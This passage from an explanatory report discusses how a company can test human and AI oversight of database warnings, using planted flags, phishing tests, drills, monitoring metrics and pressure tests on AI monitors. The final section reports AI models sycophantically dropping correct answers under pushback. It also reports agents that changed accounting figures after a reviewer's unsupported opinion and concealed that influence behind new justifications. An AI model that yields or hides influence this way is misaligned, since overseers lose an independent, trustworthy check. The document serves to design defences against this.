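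Screeners can sometimes spot a planted image because it looks wrong, for example when a bomb seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34% of 600 planted images had such a flaw or showed an unlikely scene. But the effect on scores seems small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) estimated that removing the flaw that most helped screeners would raise the share of missed images only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Planted flags about databases could have their own flaws, such as a table name that nobody uses, but reusing real flags would avoid most of them.

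Planting threats also changes how people do the job. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, and airports plant images partly to keep screeners alert. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may come to assume a bag is safe once the machine shows that it contains no planted image. At the database company, adding ten true flags to the usual 109 would raise the share that are true from 8% to 16%, which might make engineers more careful than usual. Keeping the share at 8% would also require planting about 110 false flags, which would add to the engineers' fatigue.

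### Simulated phishing and hospital drills

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and count who clicks. As in Anthropic's experiment, no warning points out the danger. The results depend heavily on which email is sent. Ho and colleagues tested 19,789 employees of a Californian health system over eight months, and 1.8% of recipients fell for an email about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. One of the researchers said in a conference talk, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (Dameff, 2025), that whoever controls the lures controls the failure rate. A manager who sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see a large improvement even if nobody had learned anything.

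Training people after they fail a test may not help much. In the same experiment, employees who saw training material after clicking had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than those who saw none. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees, found that such training could even make people more susceptible. A button for reporting suspicious emails was more successful and let the company detect new campaigns quickly.

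Hydari and colleagues found that people who engaged with the training page after clicking a link in a phishing test were more likely to repeat the mistake than people who dismissed the page. One possible reason is that making a mistake without consequences makes people bolder. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) notes that companies often attach consequences, or the threat of them, to phishing tests. However, people who are threatened with consequences may behave well just for the test. An engineer who overrides a planted flag and then hears that nothing was at stake could also become bolder, so the explanation should describe what the real command would have done.

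Hospital drills come closer to testing the effect of authority. In the simulated resuscitations, half of the teams followed an order for a wrong dose. Staff in a simulator know that no patient is at risk, which may make them more willing either to obey or to object. Hospitals also stage unannounced emergencies on working wards. These are more realistic, but they occupy staff and equipment that a real patient may need.

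### Consent, deception and safety

The Californian employees knew that phishing tests took place, but not when. The health system assured them that the results would not affect their employment, and outside researchers received only anonymised data. These protections are a reasonable minimum for a fake email, but a planted flag with a scripted request is more intrusive because it uses the engineer's own lead to deceive them. An engineer who finds out may trust the lead less.

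The company could ask staff in advance to consent to a programme that includes planted flags and scripted requests, without telling them the dates. Staff could decline, or withdraw their results once the test has been explained to them. Publishing only group results would protect individuals, and leads shouldn't see how their own engineers responded.

Advance notice will make some engineers suspicious, so the test may underestimate how often they give way in ordinary work. The notice may also help, because an engineer who thinks the lead's request could be a test has an extra reason to refuse it and can give that reason without offending anyone.

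The planted command must not be able to run, whatever the engineer decides. A planted flag must not stop a live service if the engineer heeds it, so the tester has to release any real work it holds up within minutes. Someone outside the team should know the schedule and be able to cancel the test if a real warning appears. Everyone who saw the planted flag needs to hear that it was a test.

### What to track after launch

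The company can run such a test perhaps once or twice a year, so ordinary records have to cover the time between. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes several signs that a reviewer's attention is fading. For example, reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or the reviewer may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. To detect authority pressure, the records must also name whoever asked for the override.

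| What to record | Possible sign of trouble | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides by rank of the person asking | More overrides when a director asks than when a colleague does | Directors ask about different cases |
| Time to decision | Decisions get faster as the agent's actions get more complex | Engineers have gained experience |
| Reasons given | A superior's name appears in place of evidence | The superior supplied a fact that nobody wrote down |
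| Later outcomes | Harm follows overrides, or needless delay follows stops | A few bad cases occurred by chance |
| Muted warnings and changed thresholds | Changes cluster before deadlines | The monitor had a known fault |

To assess later outcomes, the company should review a random sample of both overridden and heeded warnings. If it reviews only the cases that went wrong, it will repeat the bias of accident reports. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, but serious harm is usually too rare to count month by month. Reviewers can instead judge whether each sampled decision was right given the evidence available at the time.

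Mitchell and colleagues point out that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. People may also change how they work just to score well. If the company rewards slow decisions, engineers will leave the window open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break is the safest of these, since staff are likely to see compulsory retraining as a punishment.

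### Testing whether the AI gives way

If people can reply to the monitor, a lead may be able to persuade it to withdraw a correct flag. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites research from 2023 and 2024 in which chat models dropped correct answers on 10% to 80% of items after a user questioned them, depending on the model and the wording. In 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues found that three commercial models changed from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15% of cases, and from wrong to right in about 44%.

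*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested six models, all since superseded, on whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the user contradicted the model's answer, the models went from right to wrong in 13% to 27.5% of trials. These figures warrant some caution. On average, 19.4% of trials went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should lower accuracy by about 13 points, but the paper reports accuracy only 6 points lower than in a separate run without pushback.

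More recent models rarely give in to pressure when they can check the claim. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with extended reasoning switched off, using a scripted user who pushed a particular answer three times. The models adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts, but in 29.7% of those about logic puzzles that took many clues to solve. On such puzzles, they gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time when they could not. Two of the models were also tested with maximum reasoning, and neither gave in during any of 1,196 conversations about reasoning problems.

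Arguments that relied on fallacies, including claims of authority, worked no better on average than plain repetition (12.9% against 15.0%). This is encouraging for a company worried that a monitor will defer to rank, but the models were tested in question-and-answer conversations, without tools or an assigned role. A monitor whose instructions identify the lead as the person in charge might respond differently.

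*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) examines a closer case, in which AI agents make accounting judgements that a human reviewer then challenges. Agents that changed their figure after an unsupported opinion from the reviewer usually gave a new justification based on the case and did not mention the reviewer. A reader of the record would think the AI and the reviewer had reached the same view independently, when there had been only one check. The database company can guard against this by keeping the monitor's original flag in the log, along with everything anyone said to the monitor before it changed its assessment.

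The company can give the monitor the same two-by-two test as the engineers, using true and false flags with and without an objection from the lead, and count how often the monitor withdraws each kind of flag. Both counts matter because a monitor that never changed its assessment would also keep its false flags. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) raises this problem with earlier studies, which mostly counted only the correct answers that models abandoned. It also found that how often models abandon right answers relative to correcting wrong ones depends on how much they can write before answering, so the test should use the same settings as the working monitor.

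A model can also weaken a warning without dropping it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that, in all five languages it examined, models often obscured their disagreement with false claims behind agreeable, indirect wording. People who score the test should therefore ask whether a hurried engineer would understand that the warning still stands.

An AI test can run thousands of times overnight, but repeating the same 20 flags covers only 20 situations. It is better to use many different flags, including some that are hard to check, since a monitor is most likely to abandon those. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* recommends a pressure test before a system enters use and after every model update.
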